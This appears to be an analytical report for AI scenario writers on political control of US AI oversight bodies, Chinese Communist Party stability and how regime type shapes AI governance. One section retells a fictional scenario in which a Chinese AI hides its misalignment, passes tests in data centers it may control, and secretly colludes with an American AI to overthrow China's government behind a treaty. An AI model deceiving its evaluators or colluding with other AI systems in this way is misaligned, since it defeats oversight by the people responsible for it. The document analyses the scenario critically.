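| Dismissals | Leaders go before their terms end, for reasons unrelated to their work | Misconduct or poor performance |
| Vacant seats | Too few members remain to take decisions, or an acting head serves for months | A slow Senate |
| Changed mandate | New tasks, a new chain of command or an end to public reports | A new threat that calls for different work |
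| Budget cuts | Findings stop in areas that the staff used to cover | Savings across the whole government |
| Loyal appointees | New leaders have close ties to the president or to the companies they oversee | A shortage of qualified people |
| Selective enforcement | Critics of the president face penalties, while friendly firms with similar faults do not | The critics' faults were worse |

One sign proves little by itself. Four or five at the same agency within two years are much harder to explain away.

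### Dismissals and empty seats

In January 2025, soon after Donald Trump began his second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board's experts investigated major hacks and were then studying a Chinese break-in at American telephone companies. A week later Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance. This left it with one member, and it needs three to take formal decisions. A federal judge found the removals unlawful that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. Neither board regulated AI, but one explained security failures in public and the other could inspect secret surveillance programs, and oversight of advanced AI needs both kinds of work.

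In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. That left two Republicans on a commission with five seats. By law a president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The dismissal letters cited none of these grounds and said only that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026).

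On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the firings were lawful and the legal limits on them unconstitutional. The ruling overturned almost all of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent on which Congress had built the independent agencies. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that such officials "exercise the president's power, not their own", while Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that even the English Crown had lacked this power (both quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026)). CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reports that the decision affects more than two dozen agencies, but not the Federal Reserve.

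A president can now take control of the FTC in a day by removing commissioners instead of waiting for their terms to end. Commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, so a seat falls vacant about every 17 months if nobody leaves early. At that rate, a president would fill a third seat, and so gain a majority, between 34 and 50 months after taking office. No party may hold more than three of the five seats, but a president can satisfy that rule by leaving the other two empty.

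### From safety institute to CAISSI

The American government's main civilian tester of AI had even less protection. In 2023 the Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency of the Commerce Department. Companies gave it access to their models voluntarily. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), arguing that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it would now also assess foreign AI and help resist foreign rules that burden American firms.

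In February 2025 the press reported plans to cut about 500 jobs at NIST. In March the agency dismissed just over 70 probationary employees, mostly recent hires, and others accepted offers to resign.

Most of the signs of political control at CAISI date from 2026. Three accounts describe them: *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the newsletter Transformer; *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times; and *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press report published in La Nación.

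| 2026 | Event | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House removes the new director, Collin Burns, after four days | Dismissal |
| May | CAISI takes down a notice of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Changed mandate |
| June | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models | Changed mandate |
| By November | Burns's successor has resigned, and the head of NIST doubles as acting director | Vacant seat |
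| By November | A White House office asks the staff to report to it informally | Changed mandate |

The last event is the least certain, since its only sources are two former officials who spoke anonymously. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward that company.

By November the center had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications.

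The center's limited influence was clear in June, when the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its staff appear to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer found that their work had little effect on the decision. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders settled the matter among themselves.

The center was not a strong regulator to begin with. No law sets out its duties, and no company has to follow its advice. It was also poorly funded before 2026. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a loan raises its current funding to about $15 million. Its British counterpart has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

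### Testing behind closed doors

CAISI went on evaluating models for the government after it stopped publishing, and it kept some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one result, DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, a private company, developed the test with CAISI and tried it on about 30 leading models. The models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. They often answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. The public learned of this useful safety research through Scale.

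Trump signed an executive order in June that put the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic spying and code-breaking, at the center of AI model testing. SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026) reports that the NSA runs classified tests to decide which models need scrutiny. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

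The government may therefore test more than it did in 2024, but outsiders can see less of that testing. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House cyber office then declined to produce key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Without them, outsiders cannot check whether the government treats companies alike.

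### The accord and Clayton's task force

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by their boards, mainly to stop AI systems from breaking into computers without permission. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it appears to have no legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering binding regulation, while El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reported that Trump had ruled it out.

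Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a Super Intelligence Force. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, defense official Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

Clayton is hard to classify as a loyal appointee. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) notes that he has no background in technology. But he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and brought cases against the crypto industry. Kupor has closer ties to the industry, as a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders back Leading the Future.

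The task force is supposed to both keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans from it. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role in nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it could not both promote reactors and regulate them well.

On September 30 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry covers the industry, so it does not look like selective enforcement. However, Ferguson, who is in charge of it, also sits on a task force that reports to the president, and since *Slaughter* the president can fire him for any reason. If the FTC dropped one company from the inquiry and pursued the others, outsiders would struggle to tell whether evidence or politics had decided it. They would have reason to ask, because a judge called part of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic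 retaliation.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the members commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws. Michael is to build a system through which companies report hacks and other incidents early. This could help, because the government would learn of accidents that companies might otherwise have disclosed weeks later.

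On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31 each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The companies choose and pay the auditors and can limit what the auditors see.

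### The administration's case

Officials argue that falling behind China would be the greater danger. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told The Wall Street Journal. David Sacks, who held the AI post before him, has warned that overzealous testing could slow companies down, whoever ran it. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) argues that the accord is better than years of rulemaking by slow agencies. The signers promised to hire auditors within about three months, far sooner than an agency could normally finish a rule.

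Security is also a reason for secrecy, because a public report on how well a model hacks could help attackers choose their tools. The Associated Press noted that some observers think a testing center closer to the president might gain prominence and money.

The argument that presidential control makes agencies answer to voters holds only if voters can see what the officials did. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Associated Press that decisions of such consequence should be explained in public. Voters cannot judge a classified finding, even when it concerns a model that the public already uses.

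Congress could address part of this concern. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A broader draft bill would authorize $100 million and have the center license private auditors. Such laws would protect the center's duties but probably would not protect its director from removal. The Court left a narrow exception for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". A center that only tested models and published results might qualify, but one that licensed auditors almost certainly would not. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving the center powers such as licensing and protecting its director.

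Congress could protect the findings by requiring the center to send every assessment to committee members from both parties within a fixed time. A president could still fire the director, but only after Congress had the report.

### Three states of one testing center

None of the futures in the five AI scenario sets depends on the purge or capture of an AI regulator. The closest examples are the committee in *AI 2027*, where the companies it supervises have seats, and "Silicon Blackmail", where companies get legislators to weaken the rules. A writer could fill this gap with a three-state variable.

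| State | Can the staff find a serious flaw? | Can they announce it without political approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Yes | Yes |
| Politically directed | Yes | No |
| Hollowed out | Rarely | It hardly matters |

CAISSI in late 2026 fits the second state best, though the lack of a permanent head and the small budget point toward the third.

Suppose that in March 2028 a company gives the government a new model 30 days before release. The company has not noticed that anyone who knows a certain prompt can make the model take over the pumps of a city's water system.

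An independent center finds the flaw on the ninth day. Its director tells the company, the agency that protects infrastructure and both parties in Congress, and plans to publish a summary on the release date. The company is still free to release the model, since testing is voluntary, but its customers would read the warning, so it spends five weeks fixing the flaw.

Testers at a politically directed center would report a flaw in a company's model to a White House office. If the company's chief executive is an ally and a Chinese rival is about to release a similar model, officials might classify the report and let the release go ahead. If the chief executive has criticized the president, they might ban the model and keep the ban after the company has fixed the flaw. Political direction can therefore make oversight too weak or too harsh, and companies learn to put good relations with the White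 House ahead of good safeguards.

In one scenario, the government's AI testing center has been cut to four testers and an acting director. The 30-day testing period ends before anyone checks whether the model can help attack water systems, and the company truthfully announces that the government has tested its model. In May, criminals find a prompt that gets the model to help with such attacks. The president, with few experts to consult, orders every comparable American model offline, using emergency powers that a good test would have made unnecessary.

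The last two centers look alike from outside before the accident because neither publishes anything. One clue is whether companies credit government testers in the safety documents they release with their models. Transformer found that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several flaws found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This suggests that CAISI has weak capacity, although the documents would not include classified findings.

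A lack of published warnings is evidence that an oversight center may not be independent. Suppose an independent center would publish a warning about one model in five, while one that was politically directed or stripped of its capacity would never publish any. An independent center would then have only an 11 percent chance of issuing no warnings across ten releases. After ten releases without a warning, someone who began with even odds that the center was independent should lower that probability to about 10 percent.

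The states also differ in how easily a later government can reverse them. A new president in January 2029 could end political direction of a center with one order, because the testers would still be there. Rebuilding a hollowed-out center could take years, because it would need new staff, computing power and the companies' trust. But good testers may not stay long at a center that cannot publish their work, so political direction may also become harder to undo the longer it lasts.

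## Assumptions about the stability of the Chinese Communist Party

AI scenarios usually assume that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) stays in power and acts with one set of aims. The party already directs the courts, the legislature and the agencies that oversee AI companies, so China has no close equivalent to the struggle between a president and independent institutions that matters so much in American scenarios. But the party could lose power, or its leadership could change.

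Until its last pages, *AI 2027* treats the Chinese Communist Party as stable and unified, as AI scenarios typically do. In mid-2026 the General Secretary starts to nationalize Chinese AI research. Hawks in the party urge him on, and some members suggest blockading Taiwan, but no general, province or faction has its own plans for the technology. The story also covers the autumn of 2027 without mentioning the party congress due around then. Arguments for keeping ahead of China make the same assumption about the party.

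Assuming that the Chinese Communist Party will stay in power is different from assuming that its leaders will stay united. A party can govern for decades while its leaders purge one another, as happened in China under Mao. The evidence that the party will last is much stronger than the evidence that it will remain united.

### The Chinese revolution in *AI 2027*

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the Chinese system DeepCent-2 works in the army and advises the government by June 2028. American diplomats warn that it is probably misaligned and offer a set of tests. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests in data centers whose security DeepCent-2 may already control, and DeepCent-2 passes.

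In July DeepCent-2 secretly admits to the American system, Safer-4, that it cares nothing for China. The two AIs agree to divide the resources of space, with the larger share going to Safer-4. In return for a few percent more, DeepCent-2 agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. The AIs hide the deal behind a peace treaty that both countries welcome. Under the treaty, both countries replace their chips with new ones that run only a jointly designed AI, whose first priority is to enforce the secret deal. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty.

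Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread through China, and the party's AI systems sabotage the crackdown. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, and then elections. Similar events happen elsewhere, and countries join a world government that carries the United Nations name but that the United States clearly controls.

This mechanism requires several conditions besides a disloyal AI. The party must have automated its police and army so thoroughly that human officers cannot take over when the machines fail. One AI system, or several that cooperate, must run both forces, because a single betrayal might not be enough if the army and the police used rival developers' AI. DeepCent-2 must also hide its aims for about two years from people whom the Americans have warned. Finally, a large protest must start, which the AI Futures Project describes as surprisingly widespread but does not explain.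 The AI Futures Project also does not say who commands the army or organizes the elections after the coup.

In the story's ending, the party loses power because it accepted an arms control treaty that put jointly designed AI into its chips. The story would give a Chinese official a good reason to refuse such a treaty, even if the treaty made both countries safer.

### How Chinese outlets retold the story

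Most Chinese-language coverage left these passages out. In April 2025, Sina Finance and the news site The Paper both carried an article whose version of the timeline had no entries about China. A presenter on the video site Bilibili explained most of the plot, including China's part in the race, but skipped the protests of 2030. One blogger's summary of the slower ending goes from the American consolidation of computing power to the world government without mentioning a coup. Another blogger described the Chinese AI's betrayal, but called China "East Big" and may have been writing from abroad.

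Self-censorship probably explains most of this, since readers in China could still open the English original without special software. A discussion of it on the question-and-answer site Zhihu drew about 155,000 views, and many contributors objected to China's role as the antagonist. One, Zhang Shengwu, argued that geopolitical instability and human factors could upset the forecast. Foreign scenario writers can therefore learn about their own timelines and bias from Chinese critics, but they will rarely hear an open Chinese opinion on whether the party could fall.

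### Futures by China specialists

China specialists have written scenarios in which the party's rule is in doubt, though AI is seldom the cause. RAND's *China's Grand Strategy* (2020) describes four possible Chinas in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Problems threaten the regime's existence only in the imploding China. RAND's researchers thought this outcome unlikely because Chinese leaders had shown skill at planning and surviving crises, and they considered an ascendant or a stagnant China most plausible. The four futures differ in how far Beijing achieves its goals, so the regime's fate follows from its success or failure and does not vary independently.

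Twelve scholars from Australia, India, Japan and the United States ranked more than 125 factors, including domestic politics, before writing four scenarios for 2030 in ORF America's *Foursight*.

Other specialists have concentrated on who will follow Xi Jinping, who has led the party since 2012. In 2018 China abolished the limit of two terms for its president, and Xi has not named an heir. Jude Blanchette and Richard McGregor examined the consequences in CSIS's *After Xi* (2021), which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, published with Australia's Lowy Institute. They argue that Xi has strengthened himself by destroying the power-sharing norms that had evolved since the 1980s. They consider four possibilities:

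- Xi hands over power in 2022.
- He retires at a later congress, in 2027 or 2032.
- Rivals challenge or overthrow him.
- He dies or becomes incapacitated.

Xi Jinping took a third term in 2022, which ruled out a handover of power that year. According to Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma*, he will probably rule until he dies and is unlikely to choose an heir long before then. The succession is also unlikely to be orderly, because rival political networks will compete and party rules are easy to manipulate. However, Li (2021) notes in *Succeeding Xi Jinping* that skeptics think others exaggerate the political significance of Xi's moves.

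Autocratic regimes usually survive the death of a leader in office. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92 percent of cases. Xi will be 74 at the 2027 congress. An illustrative yearly risk of death or incapacity of 3 percent would add up to about 14 percent over a five-year term. Multiplying this by the 8 percent of cases in which the regime did not survive gives a chance of only about 1 percent that the party falls this way during the term. Scenario writers can therefore reasonably assume that the party stays in power. But a 14 percent chance that China loses its leader without a settled successor is too large to ignore, and a scenario could include it as an exogenous event.

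### Purges before the 2027 congress

Events since those studies make an orderly succession look harder. In October 2026 the Central Committee, the largest of the party's top decision-making bodies, met to approve stricter party discipline. Only 279 of the 376 full and alternate members named in 2022 attended, and the absence rate of 25.8 percent was the highest since Mao's time, according to The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences*. The committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 officials, including Zhang Youxia, formerly one of the country's top generals. Three sitting members of the Politburo, the party's inner leadership, have fallen from power during the current term, the most since 1980.

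The purge has hit the armed forces hardest. The Central Military Commission, which commands them, had seven members in 2022. Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin remain, and Zhang has spent his career enforcing discipline, not commanding troops. Rishika Singh's *How Xi Jinping’s sweeping military purge echoed*, in The Indian Express, cites the analyst Suyash Desai's estimate that the purge has removed more than 55 percent of the officers at the highest ranks. The Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles, lost two commanders in barely two years.

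Observers interpret these figures differently. The party presents them as a sign of strength. The *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (Xinhua, 2026) claims that the party has found two ways to escape the historical cycle of rise and fall: the people's oversight of government and the party's reform of itself. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute similarly told Reuters that Xi seems to accept short-term disruption in order to build a disciplined system that will outlast him.

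In The Straits Times' *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*, Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore estimates that the party has expelled about a fifth of the Central Committee's full members. He thinks the expulsions show that Xi has the party's endorsement and that they prepare the way for a fourth term. The expelled members won their seats in 2022, when Xi's anti-corruption campaign had already had ten years to filter them out.

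Under either interpretation, the purges could make Xi safer now but the army less stable after him. Generals who may be purged next can hardly trust one another enough to plan a coup, so the purges probably protect Xi while he is alive. But they also leave no experienced commander with the standing to hold the army together after he dies. A ruler who distrusts his generals also has more reason to want weapons that obey him directly, which is the first risk factor Forethought describes.

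### Evidence that AI strengthens the party

The strongest quantitative evidence comes from "AI-tocracy" (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023), which compares 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. In the quarter after an episode of unrest, local governments bought significantly more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras to use with it.

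It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places with the most unrest buy the most equipment. Beraja and his co-authors got around this problem by using weather, which affects how likely protests are but is outside police control. Weather that makes protests more likely led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than in other places.

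Firms that won a facial-recognition contract produced about 49 percent more software in the two years after the contract than before it. It therefore seems that AI helps the party suppress protest and that the party's spending helps the AI industry grow.

The study covers local protests that reached the news, so it provides little evidence about a nationwide revolt. Police forces that buy cameras may also take other measures that discourage protest. The data also end before November 2022, when crowds in many cities defied the "zero-COVID" lockdowns despite the cameras. Police reportedly used phone records and facial recognition to find participants afterwards. The technology may be better at discouraging further protests than at preventing a large initial one.

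### How AI could repeat the party's errors

In "Spirals of Delusion", a 2022 essay in Foreign Affairs, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI could make autocrats' judgment worse. Elections, newspapers and open complaints warn a democratic government when a policy is failing. An autocrat has fewer warnings and may hope that machine learning can replace them by inferring what people want from what they do. But citizens hide their opinions and officials their failures, which distorts the data. A model trained on these data reproduces what the party already believes, and its answers look objective.

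Suppose two counties each have 1,000 angry residents. In the first, 300 of them complain online. In the second, only 30 complain, because past arrests have taught people to keep quiet. A model trained on complaints would rate the first county ten times as dangerous. Beijing would send police and money there, and a revolt in the second county would come as a surprise.

According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, local officials and citizens both distort the data Beijing collects. Local officials want to prevent protests and petitions, so they manipulate the measures by which Beijing judges them. Citizens wear masks, use coded language and move to private chats. If the controls catch too many people and cause a backlash, Beijing loosens them abruptly and repairs the damage with propaganda. Zero-COVID followed this pattern, with nearly three years of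 rigid enforcement, then protests, then a swift reversal.

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of the argument on Chinese censorship data in "The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control". He found that AI censored less accurately when earlier censorship had removed more from its training data. The loss of accuracy was larger during crises, when people reveal what they really think. More data did not easily solve the problem, although text from freer countries helped.

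These findings are compatible with "AI-tocracy". Surveillance could reduce the number of protests, but the party would then lose the kind of signal that led it to end zero-COVID. It would face fewer crises but be less likely to anticipate them. A scenario could therefore include a surprisingly large protest around 2030 without needing a treacherous superintelligence to explain it. The party has other sources of information, such as confidential reports and complaint hotlines, and a capable AI that was free to criticize policy might even keep it better informed. It is unclear whether anyone would dare to build one, since Chinese rules already require chatbots to uphold official values.

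### Four branches and one AI agreement

Suppose that in 2028 China and the United States agree to limit the size of AI training runs and to admit each other's inspectors to large data centers. Whether Beijing could keep its side of the agreement would depend partly on who ruled China and how.

| Branch | How it could begin | Beijing's ability to keep the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stable collective rule | Xi shares power and names an heir | Good, once the leaders have agreed |
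| Personal rule hardened by AI | Xi stays on, and automated forces obey him directly | High if he wants to, but nobody can hold him to it |
| Succession crisis during an AI race | Xi dies or falls ill without an heir | Poor until one side wins |
| Liberalization | A divided leadership answers protests with free elections | Poor during the transition, probably better later |

**Stable collective rule.** Several leaders would have to accept the terms, which would take time and let the army bargain for exemptions. But most of them would still be in office after the top leader left. Such systems also tend to last. Barbara Geddes's 1999 comparison of postwar autocracies found that single-party regimes survived about 23 years on average, compared with 15 for personal dictatorships and 9 for military regimes. The clearest early sign of collective rule would be the appointment of a younger civilian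 as vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, the post Xi received in 2010, two years before he became leader. China has been moving away from collective rule since 2018.

The scenario in which AI strengthens Xi's personal rule requires the fewest changes from the present, since analysts widely expect him to win another term. A Chinese company would probably obey an order to stop a training run the same day. Xi could just as easily order a secret run, and no court, newspaper or colleague could object. He might also break the agreement without knowing it, because officials afraid to give him bad news would report full compliance. Inspectors would be most valuable in this scenario, but a ruler who relied on AI to control his army would have strong reasons to keep foreigners away from those systems.

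**Succession crisis during an AI race.** If Xi had a stroke in March 2029, when the United States and China were months away from superintelligence, one contender might control the police while another had the army's support. Both would want the largest data center. Its managers might receive conflicting orders about the inspectors, and neither contender would want to look weak by letting them in. Such a crisis might be short. Mao's successors arrested his widow and her allies within a month of his death in September 1976. New rulers may also want calm abroad, as the Soviet leaders did when they accepted an armistice in Korea less than five months after Stalin died in 1953.

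Chinese policy might change less than the country's leadership. An article in The Asan Forum, a journal on Asian affairs, points out that China's present course began before Xi. Whether it continues depends on whether his successors share earlier leaders' views of what keeps the country stable and increases its influence. An agreement that served both stability and influence could outlast Xi's rule.

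If China liberalized, a free press and an elected legislature could expose a secret training run, which would eventually make China's promises easier to believe. In the meantime, new parties could campaign against a treaty the old regime had signed, and the central government might lose control of companies and provinces. The Soviet Union signed the START I treaty on nuclear weapons in July 1991 and broke up that December. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took on its obligations, but the treaty did not enter into force until December 1994. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from unreliable assistants to superintelligence in less time than START I took to enter into force.

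Checks built into the chips would depend less on who ruled, because the chips would report what they were computing regardless of which government was in power. The AI Futures Project describes such a scheme, in which each country helps design the other's monitoring devices and supervises their installation. The scheme still needs regular visits by inspectors to check for tampering, and in a succession crisis there might be nobody with the authority to let them in.

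## How regime change alters the strength of AI governance

The rules a country makes for AI at home depend on its regime, much as who rules China would help decide whether Beijing could keep an international agreement on AI. AI governance strength is how far a state can make and enforce binding rules on those who build and use advanced AI, including the state itself. This is a demanding standard, because a government can tightly control AI companies while facing no outside control over its own use of AI.

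A scenario writer may want to put regime trajectory on one axis, from stable democracy to backsliding, and governance strength on the other. All four combinations are possible, but the axes overlap. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index measures whether courts and legislatures can restrain the executive, and an AI rule binds the police or the army only if those institutions can do so. In the United States, the scores for judicial and congressional constraints both fell in 2025, and Pew Research Center notes that both reached their lowest levels in more than 100 years. A fall in those scores is therefore also a fall in one half of AI governance strength.

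### Who makes a rule bind the state

In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to look for welfare fraud, violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using it. The same year an English appeal court found that the South Wales police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Neither country had an AI law at the time. The judges applied general rules on privacy, data protection and equality, so courts in a democracy with few AI rules can still restrain the government's use of AI.

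Judges need someone to bring them a case, and that usually requires a leak or a persistent reporter. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. Journalists and a few members of parliament spent years uncovering this before the government resigned over it in January 2021. Whistleblowers can expose abuses sooner if the law protects them. California law protects employees of frontier AI developers who report serious dangers, but it doesn't cover a federal official who sees an agency misuse a model.

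Russia has rules without these outside checks. Sania and colleagues describe a 2022 law that restricts how organizations handle biometric data but exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement. The exemption covers police who use the Moscow metro's payment system against protesters. The European Union's AI Act also excludes military and national security uses, but people in most EU countries can still challenge such uses under other laws, before judges the government does not control.

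A leader who weakens the courts and the press does not need to repeal an AI law to escape its limits. The law can remain in effect, and the government can keep enforcing it against companies.

### Deadlock in democracies, speed in autocracies

The same checks can stop a democracy from making rules at all. In the United States, a bill normally needs the support of the House, 60 of 100 senators and the president, and Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but it has not agreed on federal rules to replace them. Canada's proposed AI law died in January 2025, two and a half years after its introduction, when the prime minister had Parliament suspended.

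Voters are probably not the main obstacle to strong AI governance. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found broad support for regulation that did not depend on people's ideology or trust in government. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. It is easy to support regulation in general, however, and people who do may still disagree about liability, costs or whether state or national governments should decide.

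China's regulators move much faster. They published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the final version took effect that August. Rules for AI that imitates a human companion went from draft in December 2025 to law on July 15, 2026. The draft required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine and to intervene when a user became dependent on it. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents as the July date approached.

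China adopted its generative-AI rules quickly but still consulted on them. The 2023 draft required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, while the final text requires only that they take effective measures to improve it. But the rules cover only services offered to the public, so they don't apply to a police force that runs a model for its own analysis, and no independent court or newspaper can question that exemption. Under the full definition, China's AI governance is therefore strong toward companies but weak toward the state.

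The European Union is slower and binds more actors. It proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models only on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can appeal fines to the EU's courts.

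The Act is weaker against governments. National authorities supervise how police and ministries use AI, and each member state decides whether and how much its own public bodies can be fined. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review. A backsliding member state could therefore do a lot to protect its own police from the Act, but little to protect a favored AI developer from Brussels.

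### Comparisons across countries

Researchers have compared AI policies in many countries but have rarely tested whether regime type explains the differences. GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, distinguishes a rights-based European approach, American deregulation, and a state-led model in autocracies such as China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Countries that were liberal democracies at the time chose the first two, so regime type alone cannot explain the pattern.

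McIlvaney (2025), an undergraduate thesis at McMaster University, relates V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index to four kinds of AI policy recorded by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD): governance, guidance and regulation, financial support, and other incentives. The last two promote AI, so a country can have many policies but few binding rules. A count of policies also cannot show whether anyone enforces the rules.

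*Critically Comparing Global AI Regulations* (2025) examined documents from 64 countries, the EU and the African Union, looking among other things for hedged language that could make rules hard to enforce. It found signs that industry had captured regulation in North and South America. Those continents contain liberal democracies, backsliding democracies and autocracies, so company influence does not seem limited to one type of regime.

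Public opinion may differ more clearly between regime types. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) uses surveys from 47 countries and finds that democracy partly explains why people in emerging countries accept AI more readily than people elsewhere. This suggests that citizens of democracies are warier of AI. They can also vote on that concern, though it does not necessarily lead to stricter rules.

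These comparisons do not show what happens to AI rules when a country's regime changes. Few countries have changed regime since AI laws began to appear, and the 27 EU members share one law, so they are not separate tests. South Korea offers one informative case. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on December 3, 2024, and the National Assembly voted it down within hours. On December 26, after impeaching Yoon, the assembly passed a general AI law, which took effect in January 2026. So a failed seizure of power need not delay AI rules if the legislature survives.

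### The four combinations

**Stable democracy, strong rules.** In this scenario, the European Commission orders a developer in 2028 to fix a model that helps criminals break into hospital networks. The developer sues, loses and complies. A year later, a national court stops the police from using the same model to predict who will join protests. Denmark is the closest current example. It is an EU member, and Nord and colleagues place it among the three countries with the highest democracy scores. However, it has no leading AI company, so its rules apply to the strongest systems only when someone wants to sell or use them in Europe.

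**Stable democracy, weak rules.** Elections are fair and ministers obey the courts, but three coalition governments in a row fall before passing their AI bills. When an AI system disrupts payments nationwide, ministers can only ask the developer to cooperate. The nearest example is Japan, whose 2025 AI law promotes research and use and expects companies to cooperate but contains no penalties. Because voters can still elect a government that passes a stricter law, this future is easier to correct than either backsliding future.

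In a future that combines democratic backsliding with strong AI rules, a governing party takes over the courts and the public broadcaster. It enforces the rules strictly against foreign companies and independent media, while its own police ignore them. Slovakia resembles this future. Its government took direct control of law enforcement in 2024 and closed the Special Prosecutor's Office, yet the EU's AI Act still applies there. Such a law may do little to protect citizens. In 2025, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify participants, although the Act's restrictions on live facial recognition had applied since February. Civil liberties groups argued that the Hungarian law violated these restrictions, but it took effect anyway.

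In a scenario of democratic backsliding with weak AI rules, a president keeps AI companies' duties voluntary and replaces officials who object. Agencies use AI to choose whom to investigate, and when a leak reveals this, the White House withholds the records from Congress. The United States is the closest case, with its voluntary accord and politically directed testing center. The fit is imperfect because California and New York have passed their own AI laws and the opposition will control Congress from January 2027. The American government does have power over companies, as when a directive took two of Anthropic's models offline, but it lacks rules that apply equally to every company and to itself.

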